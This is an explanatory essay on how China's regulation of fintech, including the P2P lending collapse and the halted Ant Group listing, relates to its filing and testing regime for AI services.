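# How China's fintech boom and crackdown shaped its regulation of AI labs

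## The regulators and the tools they use

Between about 2010 and 2023, China let private financial technology (fintech) companies build some of the world's largest payment and lending businesses, then brought them under control through registration, summonses, forced restructuring and fines. Since 2022, the government has built a second regulatory regime, this one for algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). Companies register their AI services, officials test the services' responses to users, and the leading labs take unpublished instructions.

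China's regulation of AI resembles its regulation of fintech closely enough that it may have grown out of it. Control of online media, which is older than both, could also have shaped it, as could the weak Chinese economy after 2021 or the rivalry with the United States. To tell these influences apart, one needs to know who regulates what, which documents bind whom, and what officials do to a company when they want it to change.

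### The agencies

China divides the regulation of both fintech and AI among several central agencies with different goals. According to a 2021 essay in Project Syndicate, an agency's mission determines how it treats business, and the financial regulators fit that pattern. The People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank, runs monetary policy and supervises payments. As lender of last resort, it would have to rescue a giant company that failed, so it dislikes risk. It also steers credit partly by setting the reserves that banks must hold, which doesn't work on a large lender that is not a bank. The China Securities Regulatory Commission wants a stock market that attracts good companies. According to the same essay, it reportedly approved the listing of Ant Group, the payment and lending company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba, in two months instead of the usual seven or more.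 The PBOC came to regard Ant as a possible danger to the whole financial system.

The banking regulator has changed its name twice, so older documents refer to it by different names. In 2018 the government merged the banking and insurance regulators into the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission and moved their rule-drafting functions to the PBOC. In 2023 it replaced that commission with the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which covers nearly all of finance except securities and took over the PBOC's day-to-day supervision of financial holding companies. The regulator's main concern under each name has been the soundness of individual lenders and insurers.

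The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead agency for AI. It started with internet content, which is still its main concern. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the CAC expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms between 2020 and 2022, when hundreds of millions of people were getting their news and entertainment from recommendation systems that could crowd out the official top stories. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, which ties it more closely to the party leadership than an ordinary ministry is.

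By contrast, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, works to promote growth. It also runs the security review of foreign investment. When seven agencies issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, the NDRC signed second, after the CAC. Carnegie interprets the order of signatures as a measure of bureaucratic influence, which affects budgets and careers. The NDRC signed second again in April 2026, on rules for AI companions.

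The other agencies have more specific roles. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the national AI plan of 2017 but has since lost influence to the CAC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry, licenses telecommunications businesses and helps write technical standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a practitioners' guide, also lists the Ministry of Public Security, whose police deal with AI-enabled fraud and often work with the CAC. The Ministry of Commerce controls exports, including technology, so it becomes relevant only once AI companies start to sell themselves or their models abroad.

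### Which text outranks which

English-language reports tend to call every Chinese rule a "regulation", which hides differences in rank. A statute on lawmaking, reproduced in English in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), sets the order. Laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank below the constitution. Administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues, rank next. A text is an administrative regulation if and only if the premier signs it in an Order of the State Council, as NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* explains. Rules made by ministries, the PBOC or the CAC rank lower. According to LexisNexis' *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017), ministries may title their rules "provisions" or "measures" but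 not "regulations".

Ministry rules have two legal weaknesses. They all have equal authority, so when two agencies' rules conflict, the State Council has to choose between them. And a ministry may not use its rules to add to anyone's duties, cut anyone's rights or enlarge its own powers without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. That limit helps explain why AI rules rely so heavily on existing statutes about cybersecurity, data and personal information.

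National standards are technical documents outside this hierarchy. Mandatory standards, such as the 2025 standard on labeling AI-generated content, are legally binding. Companies may legally ignore recommended standards, but Legal 500 notes that regulators refer to them when judging compliance, so few companies would want to. Officials also give unpublished instructions, which have no legal rank, but a company that depends on an official's goodwill may still obey them faster than a law.

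Many of the rules in this history are "interim measures". Regulators issued them for online lending in 2016, generative AI in 2023 and AI companions in 2026. One reason is that they are faster to make than laws. A law normally goes through three rounds of deliberation in the Standing Committee, while a ministry rule needs a ministerial meeting and a signature. The legislature included an AI law in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published an official draft. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023), notes that the generative AI measures went from public draft to final text in three months.

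Another reason is that responsibilities overlap. When a matter falls to several departments and conditions are not yet right for a State Council regulation, the procedure calls for the departments to make a joint rule. Companies can expect a rule labelled "interim" to change. China Daily, a state newspaper, interprets the word in the generative AI measures as leaving room for a fuller AI law later. But the label sets no expiry date, and interim measures can stay in force for years.

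### Licences, and filings that work like them

A licence (*xuke*) is formal permission without which an activity is illegal. Since 2010, for example, a non-bank company has needed a licence from the PBOC to run a payment business. The *Administrative Licensing Law of the People's Republic of China* (2003), as reproduced by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, gives applicants a good deal of protection. The agency may not rely on undisclosed rules. It normally has 20 days to decide, which can be extended by 10. If it refuses, it must explain why, and the applicant can ask for a review or sue.

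Under the same statute, laws, State Council regulations and decisions, and, within limits, provincial legislation can create a licence, but ministry rules cannot. An agency that wants some control over a new business but has no higher-level legal basis for a licence therefore has a strong reason to use another tool.

The usual tool is a filing (*bei'an*), in which a company submits prescribed information for the record. For example, under the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, a provider whose service could sway public opinion must report the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. On paper, such a filing imposes a duty to report and does not forbid the activity. Wang (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of filings in Chinese law, considers this the essence of the tool, but also lists "filing-style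 licensing" among the abuses that companies meet in practice.

A filing works as a licence when the regulator can decline to complete it and the company cannot do business until it does. Two scholars have disagreed about whether this happens in AI. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many AI firms merely registered their security assessments with local CAC offices and needed no licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration like licensing, because they withheld their acceptance until a model satisfied them. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to settle the question through interviews, from April to June 2024, with Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process. The interviews suggested that there were two parallel systems. The algorithm registry was largely a formality, but the separate generative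 AI filing involved officials testing the model before launch, sometimes over several rounds. Sheehan's description fits the second filing well, which is the one a public chatbot has to pass.

One of the lawyers said that it is not really possible to fail. A company whose model does not pass adjusts it and tries again. The company may therefore never receive a refusal, and so has no decision to appeal or stated reasons to dispute.

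The rest of the pressure comes from other businesses. The Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains that a model that passes gets a number, which the CAC publishes. Apps must show such numbers prominently or on the product page, according to China Daily. A company that builds its app on somebody else's filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration, so it has good reason to ask the supplier for the model's number before signing a contract.

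App stores also check apps for compliance. At the end of July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed about a hundred ChatGPT-related apps from its Chinese store. In a notice quoted by Xie and Zhao, Apple told developers that they lacked a required licence and referred them to the 2022 rules on synthetic media, which require a filing. The notice also mentioned a permit from the industry ministry, so the filing may not have been the only thing missing. The 2026 rules on AI companions make such checks mandatory. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that stores must verify an app's security assessment and filing status before listing it, and must act against apps that break the rules.

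China's central government has told its agencies to stop imposing disguised licences. The General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于全面实行行政许可事项清单管理的通知* (2022) confines licensing to items on an official list. Under this notice, any requirement outside the list that makes a company apply and get approval before it may act is a disguised licence, even if the agency calls it a filing, a certification or an annual inspection. The agency must drop the requirement, change how it carries it out, or find a proper legal basis for it. A generative AI filing that a company must pass before launch seems to fit this description unless it is on the list.

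Legal scholars disagree about the legal nature of a filing. Wang argues that it is an administrative act whose form the law has not yet settled. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, acknowledges this dispute and wants the law to treat algorithm filing as a purely factual step.

### The other tools

In a security assessment, a company or its contractor reviews the risks of an online service and submits a report to the authorities. The regulator then decides whether the report is good enough. The provider of an AI companion, for instance, must submit one to the provincial CAC office before launch and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

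In a regulatory talk (*yuetan*), officials summon a company's managers and tell them what to change. Four financial agencies held one with Ant's leaders in November 2020, just before its planned listing. The companion rules also allow the CAC, the NDRC and other agencies to summon a provider's legal representative or principal officer for a talk when a service poses significant safety risks.

The next step tends to be rectification, a supervised period in which the company changes its business to meet the regulators' demands. Under the companion rules, the authorities can order a provider to correct violations by a deadline and to stop accepting new users in the meantime. If it refuses, they can shut down its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation has endangered life or health and done harm. These fines are trivial for a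 large company, but several months without new users would be a significant loss.

Window guidance consists of unpublished instructions that regulators give without a formal legal order. The term comes from central banking, where it meant quietly telling commercial banks how much to lend. According to press reports, Chinese regulators used window guidance in February 2023 to tell large technology companies not to offer access to ChatGPT. Outsiders usually learn of such guidance from leaks, so any count of cases will be too low, and a single report can be hard to confirm.

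A golden share is a small state shareholding, often about 1 percent, that carries a board seat or a veto. In 2021 a state entity linked to the CAC took 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with one of its three board seats. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) finds a similar pattern in AI companies more broadly. The state typically holds a minority stake and uses board seats and preferred shares to influence strategy, while the founders often keep running the business. Cheng and Lim work from public documents and do not claim to have captured every channel of influence.

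In a variable interest entity (VIE) structure, an offshore holding company controls a Chinese business through contracts rather than ownership. Chinese companies use it to raise foreign money in sectors where the law restricts foreign ownership, as Alibaba did when it sold shares in New York in 2014. Foreign investors own no shares in the restricted Chinese business itself, and they depend on Beijing continuing to tolerate the arrangement.

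### What "carried over" can mean

Regulators use most of these tools in both fintech and AI. The claim that they carried a tool over from fintech to AI can mean four different things, each of which requires different evidence.

The easiest possibility to check is that regulators reused legal text, because the articles can be compared directly. Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI measures requires companies to file under the 2022 algorithm rules, so text certainly carried over from the algorithm rules to the generative AI measures. This does not show whether anything in the algorithm rules came from financial regulation.

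Alternatively, the same agency may be using a tool it already knows. The PBOC and the banking regulator handled most fintech supervision, and the CAC handles most AI supervision, so this kind of continuity has to come mainly from agencies involved in both, such as the NDRC, the market regulator and the police.

Officials may also say in a speech, drafting note or interview that they learned from the first case. Such a statement would be the most direct evidence of a lesson, although officials also cite precedents to justify decisions they had already made.

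The last possibility is that both cases reflect a common habit of Chinese government, and that AI regulators took no lesson from fintech. Wang counts about 110 Chinese laws and 270 State Council regulations that involve filings of some kind. Filings are so common that the requirements for lenders and chatbots could easily have arisen separately. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that the people who wrote the AI rules had finance in mind.

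## The fintech boom and the failed registration of online lenders, 2010 to 2020

The best-documented filing requirement in Chinese fintech is the one for online lenders, which regulators announced in 2016 but never made work. By 2016, private companies had been handling payments and arranging loans for years under very few rules. Officials had kept the rules light partly on purpose.

### Why regulators held back

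China's banks were mostly state-owned and preferred large companies and richer customers. Xu, Taylor and Ren (2023), in *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole*, describe the system as one of financial repression, in which the state kept most private capital out of banking and limited the interest banks could pay on deposits. Savers earned little as a result, and in 2017 a one-year deposit still paid 1.75 percent, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's P2P 'financial refugees' face never ending wait*. Small firms and people without a credit record struggled to get bank loans, and many borrowed privately at high rates.

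Officials hoped that internet companies would reach these customers and push the banks to improve. In August 2013, two State Council documents called for innovation in online finance. In January 2015, the premier, Li Keqiang, visited WeBank, a new online bank in Shenzhen. He said he hoped such banks would force traditional ones to reform, according to *中国互联网金融投资市场专项调研*, a commercial market report from 观研报告网.

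Regulators were lenient even with companies that broke the law. In 2013 a start-up called Makev sold shares to more than 1,000 people through Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, by attaching them to membership cards. The securities regulator stopped this illegal public offering, but according to Xu and colleagues, it only told the founder to protect the existing shareholders, report regularly on the business and not do it again.

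### Payment licences and Yu'e Bao

Payments were the exception, because they had a licence and a single regulator from early on. The first online payment companies appeared around 1999 and ran for about a decade without needing permission. Alibaba built its own service, Alipay, after its founder, Jack Ma, couldn't find a bank to build one with him. The PBOC introduced the licence requirement in its Order No. 2 of 2010 and granted the first licences, including Alipay's, in May 2011. The requirement rested on this order for over a decade. The State Council regulation that now governs payments came only after the Central Financial Work Conference of 2023, according to *PBOC Officials Answer Press Questions on the Detailed Rules*.

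The licensed companies grew very fast. Over six days of the 2016 Spring Festival, users of Tencent's WeChat sent each other about 32 billion digital "red packets", small gifts of money, compared with the roughly 4.9 billion transactions PayPal handled in all of 2015.

Payment licences left open what a company could do with the money customers kept in their accounts. In June 2013 the company later called Ant launched Yu'e Bao, a money market fund where Alipay users could put spare cash. The fund invested mostly in the interbank market, where banks lend to each other and the caps on deposit interest rates did not apply. It could therefore pay far more than a bank deposit while still letting savers withdraw at any time. In effect, banks were losing low-interest deposits and then borrowing some of the same money back at higher rates.

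By January 2014 Yu'e Bao was the largest fund in China, according to China Policy's *Fair weather state support for internet finance*. In February, large banks began to cap transfers to Alipay. In March, draft rules on mobile payments would have limited users to 1,000 yuan per transaction and 10,000 yuan a year, but regulators adopted a less strict version in April. By mid-2016 Yu'e Bao managed $96 billion for more than 295 million clients.

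### The 2015 guidelines

On July 18, 2015, ten agencies jointly issued guidelines on "internet finance". The law firm Han Kun considered them the most formal and comprehensive guidelines yet from high-level authorities on the subject. Until then, according to the San Francisco Fed's *China Sets the Rules for Internet Finance*, many of the new products had been in a "grey zone" with no clear supervisor.

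The guidelines divided oversight by type of business. The PBOC kept online payments. The banking regulator got online lending, online trusts and consumer finance, the securities regulator got equity crowdfunding and online fund sales, and the insurance regulator got online insurance. The industry ministry oversaw the telecommunications side. The CAC was also one of the ten bodies that issued the guidelines.

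The text gave mixed guidance on how strict regulation should be. It stated that internet finance was still finance, with all the usual risks, but also that a new industry needed "moderately relaxed" policies. Most of its provisions were general principles, such as telling insurers to strengthen risk management. Xu and colleagues argue that this vagueness left companies free to profit from the grey areas. The vagueness mattered a great deal for online lenders because their industry was already large and detailed rules were still a year away.

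### How P2P lending grew and went wrong

A peer-to-peer (P2P) platform is a website that matches individual lenders with borrowers. In the original model, it supplies information, charges a commission and bears none of the loss if a borrower defaults. China's first, PPDai, opened in 2007. The country had about 800 platforms by the end of 2013 and 1,575 a year later. The banking regulator counted more than 3,600 in November 2015, according to Caixin's *Is China's Once-Booming P2P Sector Facing a Dead End?* (2019). Many had registered as consulting or technology companies with little capital.

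In *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?*, Huang (2022) writes that peer-to-peer lending peaked in 2017 at 2.8 trillion yuan. In dollars, that year's figure was about $328 billion, compared with $17 billion in the United States. Estimates of the number of participants vary widely. Huang gives over 4 million lenders and borrowers, while Caixin's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) gives 50 million investors at the peak.

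Nearly all the platforms gave up the original model. From about 2012 they competed for lenders by promising to repay the principal even if the borrower defaulted, and they pooled some of the lenders' money into reserve funds to back the promise. This made them unlicensed banks, exposed to runs and without deposit insurance. A few defaults could empty a reserve fund, and lenders who heard about it would rush to withdraw.

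Gu, Gui and Huang (2021), in a paper with the same title as Huang's account, present the theoretical model behind it and explain why competition made this worse. Suppose a regulator can watch only *l* platforms, and *n* platforms offer guarantees. Each has a chance of 1 − *l*/*n* of going unwatched, and in the model an unwatched platform takes the money and disappears. A regulator that can watch 100 platforms covers half of a market of 200 but only a thirtieth of a market of 3,000. Beyond a certain number of platforms, every platform earns more by offering a guarantee than by honest matching. That number is lower when investors are naive and believe that the guarantee will always hold.

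Fraud was less common than the model implies. Of 6,292 platform failures on record, the owners absconded in about 19 percent, and regulators investigated another 6 percent for possible fraud. Many of the rest closed or ran out of cash. But the model fits the largest failures much better. Gu and colleagues list fraud convictions for 27 of 30 platforms that each left more than a billion yuan unpaid.

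The most notorious online lender was Ezubao, which collapsed in December 2015. It had taken in over 50 billion yuan by offering high interest on projects that it had largely invented, and it used new investors' money to repay earlier ones. About 895,000 people were still owed 38 billion yuan, an average of about 42,000 yuan each. That month the banking regulator and other agencies published draft rules for the industry.

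### What the 2016 measures required

In August 2016, the China Banking Regulatory Commission issued the final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Business Activities of Peer-to-peer Lending*. The rules were meant to return platforms to matching lenders with borrowers. Under Article 5, a platform had to file with its local government's financial office within ten working days of getting its business licence. It then had to apply for a telecommunications permit and could not operate without doing so.

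Wan and Wang (2016), in *监管突袭，网贷监管细则一篇通*, a guide for clients of Han Kun, went through the rest. A platform had to keep its customers' money apart from its own, in custody at a bank. A person could owe at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on one platform and 1 million yuan across all of them. For a company the limits were 1 million and 5 million yuan. The measures banned platforms from:

- guaranteeing principal or interest, openly or in disguise
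- pooling lenders' money, or raising funds for themselves
- making loans directly
- splitting a long loan into a series of short investments
- packaging loans into securities, or selling funds, insurance and other financial products
- promoting loans offline, for example in shops
- arranging loans to buy shares, futures or other high-risk products

Existing platforms had twelve months to comply. Wan and Wang foresaw some of the trouble. Many borrowers needed far more than the caps allowed and came to the platforms because banks had refused them. Without a shared database, no platform could check what a borrower owed elsewhere. The penalties looked mild, but the measures put the police in charge of financial crime on the platforms, which most owners would fear more than a fine.

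Four agencies issued the measures, and the CAC's director, Xu Lin, was one of the four signatories. The agency that now leads on AI therefore helped make a filing rule for fintech more than five years before its own rules on algorithms took effect. This is a direct institutional link, but the CAC's part was small. Article 4 made it responsible for financial information services and online content, while the banking regulator wrote the rules on how platforms did business and provincial governments supervised the platforms themselves. *Guidelines for the Administration of the Registration of Peer-to-peer Lending Information Intermediaries* (Mok, 2017) lists the banking regulator, the industry ministry and the business registration authority as the issuers of the detailed filing guidelines of November 2016, but not the CAC. Shenzhen's draft filing rules gave the local CAC office a seat on the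 joint body that supervised lenders, again to deal with content and information security, but left the substantive review of filings to the districts.

### Why the filing never became a working gate

Article 5 required local offices to complete a filing as long as the documents were in order, and stated that a filing was not a judgment on a platform's ability, compliance or credit. The November 2016 guidelines repeated this disclaimer but made the process much harder. Officials were to check the documents against other data, visit the premises and interview executives. The thousands of existing platforms could not apply until local authorities had categorized them, and those that needed rectification first had to complete it and have the result approved.

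Under the guidelines, platforms also needed the filing certificate to apply for the telecommunications permit and to sign the custody agreement with a bank. An office that delayed a filing could therefore also delay the other two safeguards.

The sorting was part of a wider one-year clean-up of internet finance that the State Council had launched in April 2016. Local governments were supposed to finish the clean-up by March 2017 but did not. Standards differed from place to place, and some platforms looked for the most lenient office. In December 2017 the national office in charge of the P2P clean-up tried to impose one standard through its notice no. 57, a copy of which circulated online. Han Kun's *终极杀器-网贷平台备案大一统* (2017) explains what the notice changed.

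It set three deadlines: the end of April 2018 for the main platforms, May for those with a lot of old business that broke the rules, and June for the hardest cases. Teams from six departments were to examine accounts, trace money, sample loan contracts and make undercover visits. The senior officials of the local financial office and the local branch of the banking regulator had to sign each approval. The financial office would then publish the platform's name for at least two weeks, during which lenders, borrowers and rival platforms could report violations. Platforms founded after August 24, 2016 were in principle barred from filing. If a platform failed to file in time and carried on lending, the authorities were to cancel its telecommunications permit, block its website and tell financial institutions to stop serving it.

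By this point the filing was in effect a licence, and investors treated it as one. Han Kun noted that companies were rushing to set up platforms because they expected a filed one to be valuable. If an approved platform collapsed, its lenders would point to the signatures of the officials who had approved it, whatever the disclaimer said. Officials could avoid that blame by delaying. Xu and colleagues report that local financial offices discouraged platforms from filing, or at least did not want to attract them to their own region, and describe this as regulators pushing responsibility onto each other. That officials feared vouching for a failure is an inference from how the offices behaved, but it fits their incentives well.

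Platforms also had little time, because Beijing and Shanghai allowed 80 to 100 working days to process a filing, about as long as remained before the first deadline. Almost no platform fully met the requirements either. Shanghai's checklist of December 2017 listed violations that a platform had to correct before filing, including promises on its website or in its contracts to cover lenders' losses. Notice no. 57 also ruled out the reserve funds behind such promises, along with most of the popular products that let lenders leave early by passing their loans on to new lenders. These features had made people feel safe enough to lend, so a platform that removed them to pass the inspection risked losing its lenders before it passed.

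By the end of June 2018 very few platforms had officially passed. The largest wave of failures so far came that summer. Of the 30 biggest collapses listed by Gu and colleagues, ten happened between June and August 2018, seven of them in July. The missed deadline probably contributed, since it left lenders with no way to tell which platforms would survive. The number of lenders had also been falling since 2017, and platforms that relied on new money to repay old loans were bound to fail once it stopped coming. On July 9 Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the PBOC, announced that the clean-up would take another one or two years.

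### From registration to closure

Regulators gradually stopped trying to identify the good platforms. Tuandai, a leading platform, collapsed in March 2019, owing 14.5 billion yuan to 222,000 lenders. Lufax, the largest platform, backed by the insurer Ping An, withdrew from the business the same year. By the end of October only 427 platforms were still operating. In November the government told them to become small-loan companies within two years, with extra time for some of the largest, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's once-booming lending industry must close within two years, government notice says*.

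The number of platforms reached zero sooner than that. China Banking News reported 29 platforms at the end of June 2020, 15 at the end of August and three at the start of November. In Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020), an official of the banking regulator said that none remained by mid-November, down from a peak of about 5,000. Other official and press figures for the peak run as high as 6,000.

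In August 2020 Guo Shuqing, the head of the banking regulator, said investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan ($115 billion), according to Bloomberg's *China's Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses*. By February 2021 police had recovered assets worth over 80 billion yuan, about a tenth of the total, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). Repayment to individual lenders was slow. He Huifeng of the South China Morning Post interviewed a woman who had put 200,000 yuan into the platform Tuandai. Five years after the authorities seized it, a court told her that she would get part of her money back.

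### Payments move to a central clearing house

Over the same years, the PBOC brought the payment companies under control with much less damage. The large ones had connected directly to many banks. When a customer of one bank paid a shop that used another, Alipay could take the money into its own account at the first bank and pay the shop from its account at the second. No money moved between the two banks, so the PBOC's systems had no record of who had paid whom.

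The 2016 clean-up included a separate plan for payment companies. The PBOC then organised a clearing house, NetsUnion, in which Alipay and Tencent's payment company hold shares. It told payment companies to send their online transactions involving bank accounts through NetsUnion from the end of June 2018. It also made them deposit with the central bank the money that customers had paid in but sellers had not yet received. The companies had earned interest on these balances and, as Guo explained in a speech, *FinTech developments, challenges and supervision in China* (2020), some had used them to offer customers investments.

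The payment companies gave up a profitable arrangement, and most of them stayed in business. That same summer, the lenders' filing deadline passed with almost nothing achieved. The PBOC had an easier job because it dealt with a few hundred companies that all needed its licence, while local offices faced thousands of lenders that had never needed permission to open.

### Was the early tolerance a mistake?

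Xu and colleagues argue that in the "wait-and-see" period, regulators were so keen on innovation that Ponzi schemes could spread under the name of internet finance. In their account of the "whack-a-mole" period that followed, regulators ran a hurried campaign against whichever abuse was most visible. Online loans to university students grew rapidly after the clean-up began, and some students who could not repay killed themselves. After officials cracked down on those loans, speculation in cryptocurrency tokens surged, and in September 2017 officials banned the issuing of tokens as well. Because regulators acted mainly after the event, neither investors nor platforms could tell what would be allowed. Xu and colleagues nevertheless credit the campaign with removing 5,074 internet finance organisations from the market by May 2018 and reducing the volume of business that broke the rules by 426.5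 billion yuan.

Defenders of this tolerance usually reply that it also gave China its payment system. Guo made a version of this argument in his December 2020 speech. He said that mobile payment had brought basic financial services to the whole country, and that every adult had a bank account even in the most remote areas. He was defending his own agencies' work, but mobile payment did grow. It is hard to imagine the state banks producing that growth alone, since none of them would work with Ma at the start. Xu and colleagues also accept that early tolerance helped new businesses grow.

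This reply works better for payments than for lending. Payment companies had about ten years of freedom before they needed a licence, and the PBOC could still deal with each of them at that point. Online lenders had eight years with almost no rules, and by the time the rules came, thousands of platforms already held other people's savings. Gu and colleagues conclude that a regulator with limited capacity should set high barriers to entry and enforce the rules strictly on the few companies that get in. That would have meant fewer loans to people the banks turned away, at least for a while, but it would probably have prevented much of the fraud.

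Guo drew a similar lesson. He said regulators would apply the same rules to the same financial activity, whatever kind of company carried it out, and would not let companies seek out the weakest supervisor. He spoke five weeks after regulators halted the share listing of Ant, whose lending business was far larger than any P2P platform's.

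## Ant Group is stopped and rebuilt, 2020 to 2023

Ant got most of the money for its loans from banks, whereas the P2P platforms got theirs from individual savers. In its prospectus of October 27, 2020, Ant Group reported that at the end of June consumers owed 1.732 trillion yuan (about $258 billion) on loans made through its platform. Its two main loan products, both offered in the Alipay app, were Huabei, which worked like a credit card, and Jiebei, which offered cash loans starting at 1,000 yuan.

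Ant picked the borrowers, scored them with more than 100 credit models and suggested a credit limit to one of its roughly 100 partner banks. The bank could accept, change or reject the limit. If it accepted, it supplied the money, while Ant collected the repayments and took a fee. 98 percent of the outstanding loan balance had been either funded by partner institutions or sold to investors as securities, leaving about 2 percent on Ant's books.

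Ant's chairman, Eric Jing, told investors that Ant was a technology company, not a financial institution. Regulators were uneasy because the banks would bear nearly all the losses on borrowers whom Ant had chosen. The loans had performed well so far. Even in May 2020, during the pandemic, borrowers were more than 30 days behind on only about 3 percent of the balance. But Ant earned more by arranging more loans, and it had little of its own money in them.

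Regulators began tightening the rules in September 2020. The State Council decided that companies controlling several kinds of financial business would have to apply to the PBOC for approval as financial holding companies. That month the banking regulator also limited how much small-loan companies could borrow. Caixin's *Ant Is Hit by China's New Curbs on Micro-Lender Funding, Leverage* (2020) calculates that Ant's two small-loan companies had already sold loan-backed securities worth about 4.7 times their net assets, above the new limit of four times.

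### From the speech to the suspension

On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, spoke to bankers and regulators at the Bund Summit in Shanghai. He complained of "outdated supervision" and accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" (Elegant and Chandler, *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech*, 2020). He also likened the Basel Accords, the international capital rules for banks, to a club for the elderly (Caixin, *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works*, 2020). State media criticized him over the following days.

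On November 2, the PBOC and the banking, securities and foreign exchange regulators summoned Ma, Jing and Simon Hu, Ant's chief executive. The securities regulator announced the meeting without giving details, according to Malay Mail (2020). On the same day, the PBOC and the banking regulator published draft rules for online microlending. Guo Wuping, the banking regulator's head of consumer protection, also published a commentary on Huabei and Jiebei. He argued that companies offering such services were in effect doing the work of banks, according to Gulf Today's *China issues rules to regulate online micro lending business* (2020).

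The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing on November 3, two days before trading was due to start. In its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), the exchange noted that regulators had summoned Ant's controller and top managers, and that Ant had reported a change in the regulatory environment for financial technology. It said that because of these "material matters", Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or the disclosure requirements. The exchange cited one article of the securities regulator's listing measures and one of its own review rules.

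The exchange treated the regulatory talk as a material event, which can stop a listing. This gave the summons a legal effect it did not have by itself, since a regulatory talk is not an order. The four regulators therefore did not have to issue a formal decision against the $34.5 billion share sale.

Half of the sale was to take place in Hong Kong. Ant suspended that half itself and refunded applicants without interest on November 4 and 6, according to its announcement, *Suspension of the H Share Listing and Refund of Application Monies*.

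### Official reasons and inferred motives

The exchange did not criticize Ant's conduct in its decision. The criticism came on December 26, when the same four regulators held a second talk with the company and Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the People's Bank of China, explained it to the press. In *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*, he accused Ant of poor corporate governance, defying compliance requirements, exploiting gaps between regulators, shutting out rivals and harming consumers. He also linked the talk to a recent decision by the party leadership to prevent "disorderly capital expansion", but did not mention Ma's speech.

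Many outsiders nevertheless concluded that the government was punishing Ma. Later in November 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing Chinese officials, that Xi Jinping had personally ordered the halt after the speech. No official document confirms this. By contrast, Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, described the regulators' demands as "too technical to be persecution" in its *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group*.

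The speech does not explain most of what regulators demanded. They had already set the borrowing limit and the holding-company rules in September, and they are very unlikely to have written all of the draft microlending rules in the nine days after the speech.

The timing is harder to explain. The securities regulator had cleared the listing in October, when the prospectus already described how Ant lent. The speech is the obvious candidate for what changed in the next two weeks. But a regulator worried only about financial risk also had a reason to act before November 5, when the public would have begun to own shares in a company whose main business was about to face much stricter rules. The official documents would have been the same under either motive. The most likely explanation is that the financial regulators already wanted these changes and that the speech removed whatever political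 protection Ant had against an abrupt intervention.

### What the draft rules would have cost Ant

The draft covered about 250 online microlenders and did not name Ant, but two of its limits would have hit Ant especially hard. As Han Kun explained the day after publication, Article 15 required a microlender to fund at least 30 percent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Article 12 repeated the September limit on borrowing, under which a microlender could borrow up to the value of its net assets from banks and shareholders, and up to four times that value by selling bonds and loan-backed securities.

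With one yuan of its own capital, a lender could therefore borrow up to five more and fund six yuan of loans. Ant's two small-loan companies had net assets of 35.8 billion yuan in June 2020, according to BlockTempo, which took the figure from the prospectus. Suppose that Ant had wanted to keep all its consumer loans and that every one of them counted as a joint loan:

| Step | Calculation | Billion yuan |
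| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer loans outstanding | from the prospectus | 1,732 |
| Share on Ant's own books | 2% of 1,732 | 35 |
| Share required by the draft | 30% of 1,732 | 520 |
| Extra money to put into loans | 520 − 35 | 485 |
| Net assets needed to fund 520 | 520 ÷ 6 | 87 |
| Net assets the two lenders had | from the prospectus | 36 |
| Extra capital | 87 − 36 | 51 |

Ant would have had to put another 485 billion yuan into loans. It could have borrowed most of that, but the 51 billion yuan of extra capital would have had to come from its shareholders or its profits.

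These figures are rough. The 30 percent rule might not have covered loans that Ant introduced to a bank without funding any part of them, which would lower both totals. Ant had also already sold about 168 billion yuan of loans as securities, equal to 4.7 times net assets. The borrowing limit treated money raised this way as the lender's own borrowing. If these loans also counted towards Ant's 30 percent, the extra money needed would fall to about 317 billion yuan, but the capital requirement would stay the same.

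Ant could have afforded the capital, since the share sale would have raised roughly 230 billion yuan, more than four times the shortfall. The draft did more damage to its future growth. To add 100 yuan of lending, Ant would have needed 30 yuan on its own books, at least 5 of it capital, instead of about 2 yuan. This made Ant look much more like a bank than the technology company investors had been paying for, which grew on other people's money.

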